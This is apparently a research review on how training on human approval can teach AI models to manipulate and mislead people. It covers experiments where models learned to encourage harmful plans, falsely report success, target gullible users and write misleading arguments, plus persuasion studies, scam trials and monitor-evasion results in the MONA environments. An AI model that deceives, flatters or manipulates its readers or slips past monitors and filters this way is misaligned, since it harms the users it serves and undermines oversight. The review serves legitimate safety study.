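| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | To report success, or to put the user off booking |
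| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, and later reports back | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals their politics | To agree, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model gave mostly acceptable answers. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because their method can only turn up new behaviour by sampling replies at random, and the best-rated replies often contradicted the model's safety training. In a longer version of the paper, they report the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

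The booking setting resembles the hidden installation failures that Lang and colleagues analysed as deceptive inflation. The user rates the conversation before learning that there is no booking, so a false report of success gets a higher rating than an honest report of an error.

Action advice is closest to the hospital engineer's situation, because the text changes what the reader does and the reward depends on the result. One AI estimated how likely the simulated user was to take the risk after reading the reply. Users who took it always had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. In the hospital example, it would mean that every engineer who turned off the backup got a faster system and never lost any data.

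These conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried counting reward over as many as ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The study therefore supports the prediction that training can produce manipulation that is rewarded immediately, but it provides little evidence about grooming, where the model gives up reward now to get more later.

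### When only 2% of users reward it

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave what the researchers call gameable feedback, meaning that harmful replies could win a good rating. This assumption is reasonable for the booking setting, where nobody can see the error, but less reasonable for therapy talk, since many people value a therapist who tells them something difficult. The researchers therefore mixed gameable users, who rewarded encouragement of their harmful plans, with users who rewarded appropriate advice.

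The model also received a short profile of each user. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the therapist, while the others came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while treating the other 98% much as it had before training. According to the researchers' summary, the rate of harm among gameable users hardly depended on how rare they were.

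In one comparison, a restaurant owner asks for help with his anger towards his staff and wife. When his profile describes him as open to feedback, the model helps him look for the causes. When it describes him as easily influenced, the same model tells him the people around him are to blame and that he should be more aggressive.

Treating everyone the same way would have lost the model reward with one group or the other, so it earned the most by telling them apart. The researchers suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris is a tiny part of its training text. On this view, a company with millions of users could have enough such examples even if very few of its users were gameable.

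Standard tests mostly missed the change. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
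| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on these tests, and the one that gave risky advice scored better. None of the tests measures manipulation directly, and their questions contain no profile of a gullible user to trigger the behaviour. A company that checked only average scores would have seen little wrong with either model.

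The researchers also let a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying, in a space hidden from the user. It rarely stated a harmful purpose. Much more often, it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, although the training had never rewarded written reasoning. In one test, according to the user's profile, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the model still reasoned that recommending it was in the user's interest. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it doesn't show whether this one intended to manipulate anyone. But it suggests that a monitor looking for openly malicious plans would miss many of these cases.

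### Attempts to prevent it during training

One attempted remedy was to mix in training examples from two public collections of safe and unsafe answers. This slightly reduced harm in some settings but was not very effective, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. In therapy conversations, the harmful behaviour largely remained even though test scores improved, with sycophancy in answers falling to 0.06 and toxicity to 0.04. The model looked safer on these tests than the original model but still encouraged users' harmful plans.

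The other remedy was to filter the best-rated conversations before the next update, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove those it classified as harmful. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, including one that followed written principles, one that graded harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

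The summary gives two reasons for the filter's failures. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter recognised most harmful conversations, and by the end of training it rejected almost all of those in therapy talk. But the model could still learn from the borderline replies that passed. Among these, slightly more harmful replies earned slightly higher ratings, and the model extended the pattern to replies much worse than any it had been rewarded for.

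In booking assistance and action advice, the filter often failed to recognise the problem. It stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by telling someone interested in a film festival that reading subtitles might be tiring. Carroll (2024), in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, compared this to whack-a-mole. As long as the reward favours manipulation, removing one form leaves room for another that is harder to detect. Wei Dai had raised a similar worry about repeatedly patching a boxed AI.

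A filter may be more useful after training. GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the overt harm in therapy talk and political questions, so a company could use a similar model to block those replies before anyone reads them. The subtler replies in the other two settings would often get through. Even if most users received safe replies, the model itself could still be unsafe, and a change to the filter could let through harmful behaviour it had learned.

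### Objections to the simulated users

The first criticism is that no real person gave any feedback. Williams and colleagues reply that running the experiment with real people would be very expensive and might be unethical, because it would require repeatedly releasing a model that could encourage drug use or violence. They also argue that the simulation only has to be realistic for a small minority, since the model learned to target 2% of users. This fairly answers the claim that such harm could never arise, but the simulated gameable users were unusually consistent, and real ratings would be noisier.

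A critic on the forum LessWrong made a second objection, that the researchers had used profiles to tell the model which users were easy to manipulate. On this view, the experiment showed only that a model can learn to manipulate people when someone points them out. Micah Carroll replied in a comment that the profiles were a poor choice the team had made early on. But he argued that they had probably made manipulation harder to learn, because safety training makes a model more careful with someone described as gullible, and because the profiles did not state what kind of reply the user would reward.

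Later experiments support part of this answer. Williams and colleagues replaced the character traits that revealed which users were gameable with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In harder versions, they removed the profile. The two groups' first messages were either subtly different or identical, and when they were identical the model had to use the user's next reply to tell the groups apart. It was then harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the rest. The AI judge tended to overlook encouragement of milder problems such as overspending, so the highest rate it could record was about 90%.

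However, half the users in these later experiments were gameable, which makes guessing much safer for the model. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. It then raises the expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a clue that is 20 times as common among them makes it 95% likely that a user who shows it is gameable. If only 2% are gameable, the same clue makes it 29% likely. The experiments show that a model can target a rare group when the clues are clear, or a common group when the clues are weak. They don't show whether it would target a rare group when the clues are weak.

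The critic also pointed to an earlier experiment at Anthropic, in which models tampered with their own reward only 7 times in about 36,000 attempts, even after training designed to encourage it. Carroll's best guess was that his team's model could learn to exploit its reward more easily because each slightly more flattering reply earned a slightly higher rating. If that is right, manipulation may be one of the easier ways for a model to learn to exploit a reward, since it can begin as ordinary friendliness and grow by small steps.

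The critic concluded that companies should not rely mainly on users for ratings. Carroll replied that paid raters share some of the same weaknesses, since they cannot see everything either and also like agreement. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to differ from users in one important way. A model usually knows nothing about the particular paid rater who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

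### Approval by real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human raters become easier to mislead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, a program learns to imitate human ratings and then supplies the reward. No person scored the answers during training, but people judged samples from before and after it.

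In the first task, the model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained a model on this task with two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. The second task was programming. A pilot study had shown that raters usually check a program with a few simple tests, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

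The researchers hired 35 people to judge the story answers, giving them three minutes for each answer and access to the story. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Raters earned more money for correct judgements, and they did not know which version of a model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
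|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the answers were correct, so approval rose mainly because the wrong answers became more convincing. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison of wrong answers fair. The trained models selected or invented evidence from the stories and gave consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

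The researchers also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on these models.

### What a later check found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in this study's code, which they found while trying to build on it. (Carroll also co-led the experiment with simulated users.) During training, the code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the text that remained. The program that supplied the reward was not given the stories at all, so it could judge arguments only by how good they sounded.

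Under these conditions, the model had little chance of earning reward by answering correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter for about 98% of its answers, whatever the question. Its situation was like that of a hospital AI that must explain a failure without seeing the logs and is scored on how plausible the explanation sounds.

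They then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, with the general-preferences reward. They gave both the model and the reward program the full stories and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher rewards now corresponded to better answers. In the original study, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

It's less clear which change made the difference. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet it did not fall as the reward rose. This counts against their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original effect. The choice of model or the written reasoning may also have mattered, and they lacked the computing time to separate the two.

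Chandna and colleagues checked only part of the original study. They did not retrain a model with the other story reward or repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, they found that the program had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

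In a reply in the forum version of the critique, the original researchers defend their set-up by saying that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts and that real raters often lack the time to check a long document. Both points are plausible, but a company would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it cannot answer, and the original paper presented its methods as standard practice.

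In the study, human raters who had the story available and money at stake approved many more false answers after a model had been trained to sound right. This supports the claim that rewarding plausibility can produce text that misleads careful readers. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect when honest work would also earn reward.

### From these experiments to commercial models

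Together, the two studies show that a model can learn to manipulate people when training rewards it, even if nobody asks it to. They can't show how often this happens in commercial training, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. Estimating the frequency would require data from real products, including how often users reward harmful replies and what the company does to prevent the model from learning from them.

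Despite their criticism, Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They note that production systems trained on user feedback have already misled people. The GPT-4o flattery episode of 2025 is one example. They question how strongly the incentive affects models trained on paid raters' judgements.

The experiments also used models far weaker than the leading ones of 2026. A more capable model can more often earn its reward honestly, as Llama 3.1 did once it could read the stories, but it may also be better at predicting what a reader will believe. Which effect matters more probably depends on the task. An engineer can test whether a database setting is faster, so greater capability should make it easier to earn the reward honestly. A user who wants reassurance may prefer a false answer however capable the model is.

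A more direct experiment would train copies of one model on different reward targets, such as the user's rating, an outsider's rating and an automatic test, and compare how they treat the same readers. Wen and colleagues did part of this by using two rewards for the story task. Both increased approval of wrong answers by about 24 percentage points, but both were imitations of human judgement.

### Rewarding each step by an overseer's judgement

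MONA, which rewards each step by an overseer's judgement of its prospects, changes the reward instead of filtering the results.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In one, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, so it can earn reward by making the tests too easy. In another, a model reviewing loan applications can pass information from one step to the next in a disguised form. In the third, a simple grid game, an agent can block the camera that monitors it. With ordinary training, the agents learned to exploit the reward over several steps. MONA prevented this even though the researchers had not built in a way to detect the exploits. No human reader took part, so these results concern planning across steps and not persuasion.

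An AI trained with MONA can't learn strategies whose value the overseer misses. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, rejects the method mainly because he thinks it limits the AI's capabilities too much. The concern is most serious for research, where people often recognise a good idea only after seeing where it leads. A company using MONA could fall behind a competitor that rewards final results.

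One reply is that the overseer only has to recognise a good step, which is often easier than inventing one. The AI can still use trial and error within each step. Designers can also choose how much of the AI's foresight comes from training on results and how much from the overseer, accepting some risk in return for performance. How much capability this preserves depends on the task. The hospital engineer could probably judge whether copying the database before a change is sensible, but might reject an unfamiliar design that would have worked better.

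Byrnes also worries that an AI trained only on short-term rewards might develop long-term aims anyway. A defender of MONA replied that this shows only that the method might fail, and Byrnes agreed.

MONA would have helped with only some of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues observed. In therapy talk, the user rates a single reply immediately, so there are no later rewards for MONA to exclude, and the harmful encouragement would still be rewarded. In action advice, part of the reward comes after the user has taken the risk and enjoyed it. MONA would not count those later ratings towards the first reply, and an overseer who recognised the danger could give that reply a low score. But if the overseer found the reassuring advice as convincing as the user did, the model would still learn to give it.

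## Experiments on how far AI text moves its readers

A model that has learned to win approval endangers its operator only if its text changes what the operator believes or does. Researchers measure this effect by having people read AI-written text and recording their opinions or actions. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to persuade or mislead, so the results show how much AI text can influence readers but not which rewards would lead an AI to use that influence.

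The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of this work, covering dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the institute and at Oxford, was a lead author of two large 2026 studies. One compared AI with expert human persuaders, and the other measured whether people acted after talking with an AI.

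### Comparison with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comprising 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a human or one of six models from four companies, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

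| Human persuaders | Number | Background | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Online workers with no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Best performers from a contest of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
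| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Debaters from the same group after two four-hour coaching sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers coached them by letting them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not rise by more than chance could explain.

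The AI moved opinion by about 14 points on average, for example from 40 to 54. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The researchers also estimated each human's effect separately, and the most persuasive human moved opinion 4 points less than the AI did on average.

The comparison covers typed conversations between strangers, which suit a language model. The humans could not paste in prepared text, and a friend, a doctor or an experienced salesperson might do better than any of these groups. But a text-only AI can communicate only through typed conversation, so the restriction to that format matters less for the operator than it would for a politician.

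When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. This fading does little to protect the hospital, because the engineer may change the live system within minutes of reading an answer.

### Holding the AI to human length and speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version that wrote about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before replying. This version's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

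The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human persuaders and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

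The number of claims an AI makes may matter a great deal on average without being what makes every model persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and found that AI conversations changed political opinions more than campaign advertisements did. They also compared a plain instruction to persuade with one that told the model to rely on information. For GPT-4.1, the plain instruction raised the share of people taking the model's side by 17.1 percentage points, and the information instruction raised it by 12.7. For the three other models in the comparison, the information instruction did slightly better.

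A hospital could cap the length of its AI's answers, as the experiment did. The experiment suggests that this would reduce the AI's influence but leave most of it. The cap removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, but the AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about 70% as much as the unrestricted AI did.

The researchers restricted length and speed together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Conversations also lasted at most ten exchanges. If each message were limited but the number of messages were not, an AI could still make its 37 claims over a longer conversation. A cap on the total would prevent this, but it would also restrict honest advice somewhat. Participants who talked to the restricted AI rated it about 12 points lower, out of 100, for how much they had learned. At the hospital, the AI might leave out a warning about the backup to stay within the cap.

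The low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers, is much more restricted than an AI that can write 55 words. It cannot give even one supporting claim, so this experiment cannot show how much influence it would still have.

### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion does harm only if the operator acts on it, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did with money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. When participants received a new bonus four and a half months later,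 neither effect was detectable.

In the other large study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes. Some of them discussed a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. To sign it, they had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The researchers told the models to win signatures without revealing that they were trying to persuade. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used several newer models and instructions aimed at getting people to act.

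The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change support for a petition, but the least effective of eight approaches at getting people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model combine all the approaches. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who did not.

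This makes the claim about unsafe acts more likely to hold. An AI would not have to change the engineer's view of backups if the engineer already suspected that this one was redundant and had not got round to removing it. A message that prompted the engineer to remove it might contain no false statement for a colleague to catch. The same point also weakens the explanation based on the number of claims, which came from experiments on opinion.

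The evidence that changes in opinion and action are not linked is weaker than the evidence that the conversations affect either one. It comes from comparing 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and 8 in the other, and the versions in the second differed little in how many signatures they produced. With so little variation, even a real link between changed opinions and signatures would be hard to detect.

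Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are also small acts that many people would be glad to have done. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their results may not extend to higher-stakes decisions. The results are evidence that a short text conversation can get people to act, but not that it can get them to act against their own interests.

### Hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could steer people towards choices that were bad for them. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, either about spending money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that probably did not exist and one whose low price hid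 a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

One version of the AI, built on GPT-4o, tried to help. Another had a secret target among the harmful options. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points if the participant chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

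When the AI had the secret target, participants moved to a harmful option in about 61% of the financial cases, compared with 28% or 36% for the helpful AI (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional cases, the rates were 42% and 13%. Adding the list of tactics did not change how often people moved to a harmful option. The points existed only in the instructions, and no training took place, so a stated aim was enough to produce these effects in a model that could already write persuasively.

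Participants' opinions of the AI matter for any reward based on ratings. In the emotional cases, 86% of participants found the manipulative AI helpful, and 87% said the same of the helpful one. In the financial cases, the figures were 87% and 98%. If the engineer's scores were like the ratings in the emotional cases, they would do almost nothing to discourage manipulation.

In the financial cases, 13% of participants who talked to the manipulative AI mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, as did 29% of those who talked to the version with the list of tactics. In the earlier hospital example, a manipulative answer scored 0.90 if the engineer missed the manipulation and zero otherwise, so manipulation had the higher expected reward as long as the engineer noticed it less than 22% of the time. The first figure is below that threshold and the second is above it. The comparison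 is loose, because Sabour and colleagues did not ask directly about hidden motives, and an uneasy participant did not necessarily give the AI a score of zero. But it suggests that obvious tactics could reduce an AI's reward without gaining it anything.

The products in this study were imaginary and nobody lost any money, so participants may have chosen more carelessly than they would with real products. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes a stricter test. Participants receive a real bonus of about £1 and decide whether to keep it or invest it in the plan they chose after the conversation.

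Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied conversations closer to everyday use. Their 1,035 British and American participants chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Some versions of the model had a hidden aim that served the system's owner, such as encouraging dependence on the AI or the sharing of personal data. Other versions had a hidden aim that was good for the user, or none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related belief, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

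The researchers then tried four existing automatic methods for assessing manipulation and persuasion, but the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. A filter that looks for manipulative wording could therefore block harmless messages and pass the ones that change minds. Asking a language model to predict the change directly worked better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. These predictions accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation among readers, and some models consistently predicted too much change or too little.

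Paul Christiano's case for screening messages assumed that a defender can forecast a reader's response as well as the attacker can. Such forecasts are still poor. This would also hamper an attacker that used forecasts to choose its messages, but not a model trained on readers' responses, which doesn't need them.

Each of these conversations took place in a single sitting. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a week-long experiment. Researchers from four universities imitated a fraud in which a criminal poses as a friend or romantic partner before proposing a bad investment. Each of the 22 participants, unaware of the scam, exchanged messages with two strangers, a human playing the scammer and a chatbot instructed to pretend to be human. When the chatbot asked participants to download an app, 46% agreed, compared with 18% when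 the human asked. Participants trusted the chatbot more and sent it about 80% of their messages.

This experiment comes closest to grooming among those on readers. The requested act also resembles something an operator could do, since installing unknown software can compromise a computer. But the percentages represent roughly ten people and four people. With so few participants, the chatbot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 65%. The participants also believed the chatbot was a person, whereas an operator knows that the text comes from an AI.

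*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports the same two percentages from a study called *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which appears to be the same experiment. It adds that popular safety filters detected none of the scam conversations. A friendly conversation that builds trust contains little for a filter to flag before the request.

### Arguing for a false conclusion

People might better resist an AI that argues for a false claim, because good evidence for such claims is harder to find. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a government plot behind the 11 September 2001 attacks. An AI then argued for or against it. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

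In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards trained away. The model lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued for it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results, so its safeguards offered no noticeable protection. The truth did have an advantage in producing large shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

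Telling the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments greatly reduced the effect of arguing for a theory, to 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered belief by 11.0 points. Part of the change came from refusals. The AI did not support the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and it often ended up arguing the opposite once it had begun to list facts. Even when it did support the theory, its effect was only 64% of the ordinary version's.

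The remaining effect is more worrying for an operator who hopes to catch manipulation by checking facts. Only 6% of the claims the restricted AI made for the theories were plainly false, yet belief still rose. The AI could choose suggestive facts, leave out their context and place them side by side so that they implied something untrue. Mentioning real plane crashes to keep a traveller at home works the same way. A reviewer could verify every sentence of the AI's advice about the backup and still miss that the advice as a whole was misleading.

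The instruction also works only if the model follows it, and an AI that gained reward by misleading its reader would have an incentive to ignore it. Newer models responded very differently to permission to invent evidence. In the last experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for conspiracy theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. Claude had the largest effect of the three, although only 41% of its claims were false, compared with more than 80% for the other two.

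Costello and colleagues also tested whether the false beliefs would survive correction. After the first experiment, they told the misled participants what had happened and had a second AI rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points more sceptical than at the start. Corrections also reversed the effect in the other experiments. But the corrections came immediately, and the researchers already knew that the conversations were misleading. At the hospital, somebody would first have to discover that the engineer had been misled, and if the engineer had already deleted the backup, correcting their beliefs would not bring it back.

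Readers' ratings were not a reliable safeguard here either. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it, and the AI arguing for it as more collaborative. Across all four experiments, however, people rated the AI that argued against the theory slightly higher, counting only conversations where the AI followed its instructions. A reward based on such ratings might favour truth or falsehood depending on the model.

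The last experiment found a clearer difference in what people would post publicly. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the proportion who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that proportion by at most 9 points, even with the models that had changed private belief the most. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, an engineer who must first explain a change to colleagues may be harder to mislead than one who works alone.

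### From paid participants to an operator

Most of these readers were members of the public whom researchers paid to have a conversation. An operator usually knows the subject better, and there is some evidence that knowledge helps people resist persuasion. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the policy and 5.4 among those who knew more. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to move and that people who trusted AI more were easier to move. Education made people slightly more resistant. An engineer who works with an AI every day could be harder to move because of frequent use, but may also come to trust the AI and so become easier to move.

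Choosing operators who are hard to persuade would reduce the risk but not remove it. Costello and colleagues estimated how much a person's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether the AI argued for it or against it. The difference was 39.1 points for the most easily moved quarter of participants and 17.5 points for the least easily moved quarter.

Labelling text as AI-written does not seem to warn readers enough. Hackenburg and colleagues, discussing earlier work, note that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive. But a label identifies the author without revealing any hidden aim, so it is a weak substitute for training an operator to expect manipulation and recognise how it works.

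The engineer can also check advice on a test copy, which people discussing immigration policy in a chat window could not do. This protects the engineer only if they run the check, and the AI could persuade them with a reassuring answer that they don't need to.

Other differences make the engineer an easier target. Participants had no particular reason to sign a petition until the AI brought it up, whereas the engineer asked for advice and already intends to follow it if it looks sound. Apart from the week-long scam, the conversations lasted minutes, while an operator may work with the same AI for months. The experiments also used older models than the leading ones of late 2026.

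Finally, the models were told to persuade but had not been trained on the responses of the people they talked to. The AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most of the transcripts from the comparison with experts, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their effect on the reader to train a more persuasive model. A hospital that stored each answer with the engineer's score, and trained the AI on these pairs, would be building a similar dataset about a single reader.

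## Field studies and incidents

In nearly all the experiments on readers, researchers paid people to talk with an AI that tried to change their minds. Such a conversation may never happen in ordinary use. Field studies measure what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Incidents show what particular systems have done when nobody asked them to manipulate anyone.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

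For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, such as web search and personalisation. They invited nearly five million registered voters in three US states to use it, and 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups.

For 1,422 users, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, the 632 users in one of these groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

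| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the argument (words per conversation) | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

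The standard deviation, which measures how much people's opinions differ from one another, was about 1.4 points on the five-point scale. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point change in support could easily be due to chance.

Velez and colleagues explain the gap by saying that people have to receive a persuasive message and then accept it. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the covert group had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics news item and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the covert group never encountered it.

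Rarity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the chatbot shifted the opinions of the people it did argue with by 0.068 standard deviations. Users who never received an argument therefore account for a factor of about 2, and the small effect on those who did accounts for a factor of about 5. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The researchers suggest that a brief aside in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a long, detailed discussion.

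The researchers conclude that a company wanting a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, which users and outside auditors could notice. Even with the restrained version, users in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it and used it as much as the others did.

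To test how persuasion affects reward, the researchers also took users' opening messages from 437 conversations and generated new replies under the open-persuasion instruction. They scored the new replies and the covert ones with a program that imitates users' preferences, and the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. A chatbot trained on such scores would lose reward for bringing up a subject that users had not raised, but it would lose less for slipping in a sentence or two than for lecturing them.

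### Why an operator may be easier to reach

The hospital engineer has already asked about the appointment system, so the AI doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. This removes the factor of 2 for people who never received the message. The remaining factor of 5 may also shrink, because the AI can devote its whole answer to the change it recommends.

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to the engineer's situation. During the first four weeks, they paid users to discuss social media with the same chatbot, which they instructed to present social media favourably to some users and give others a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income, although the subject and comparison group differed.

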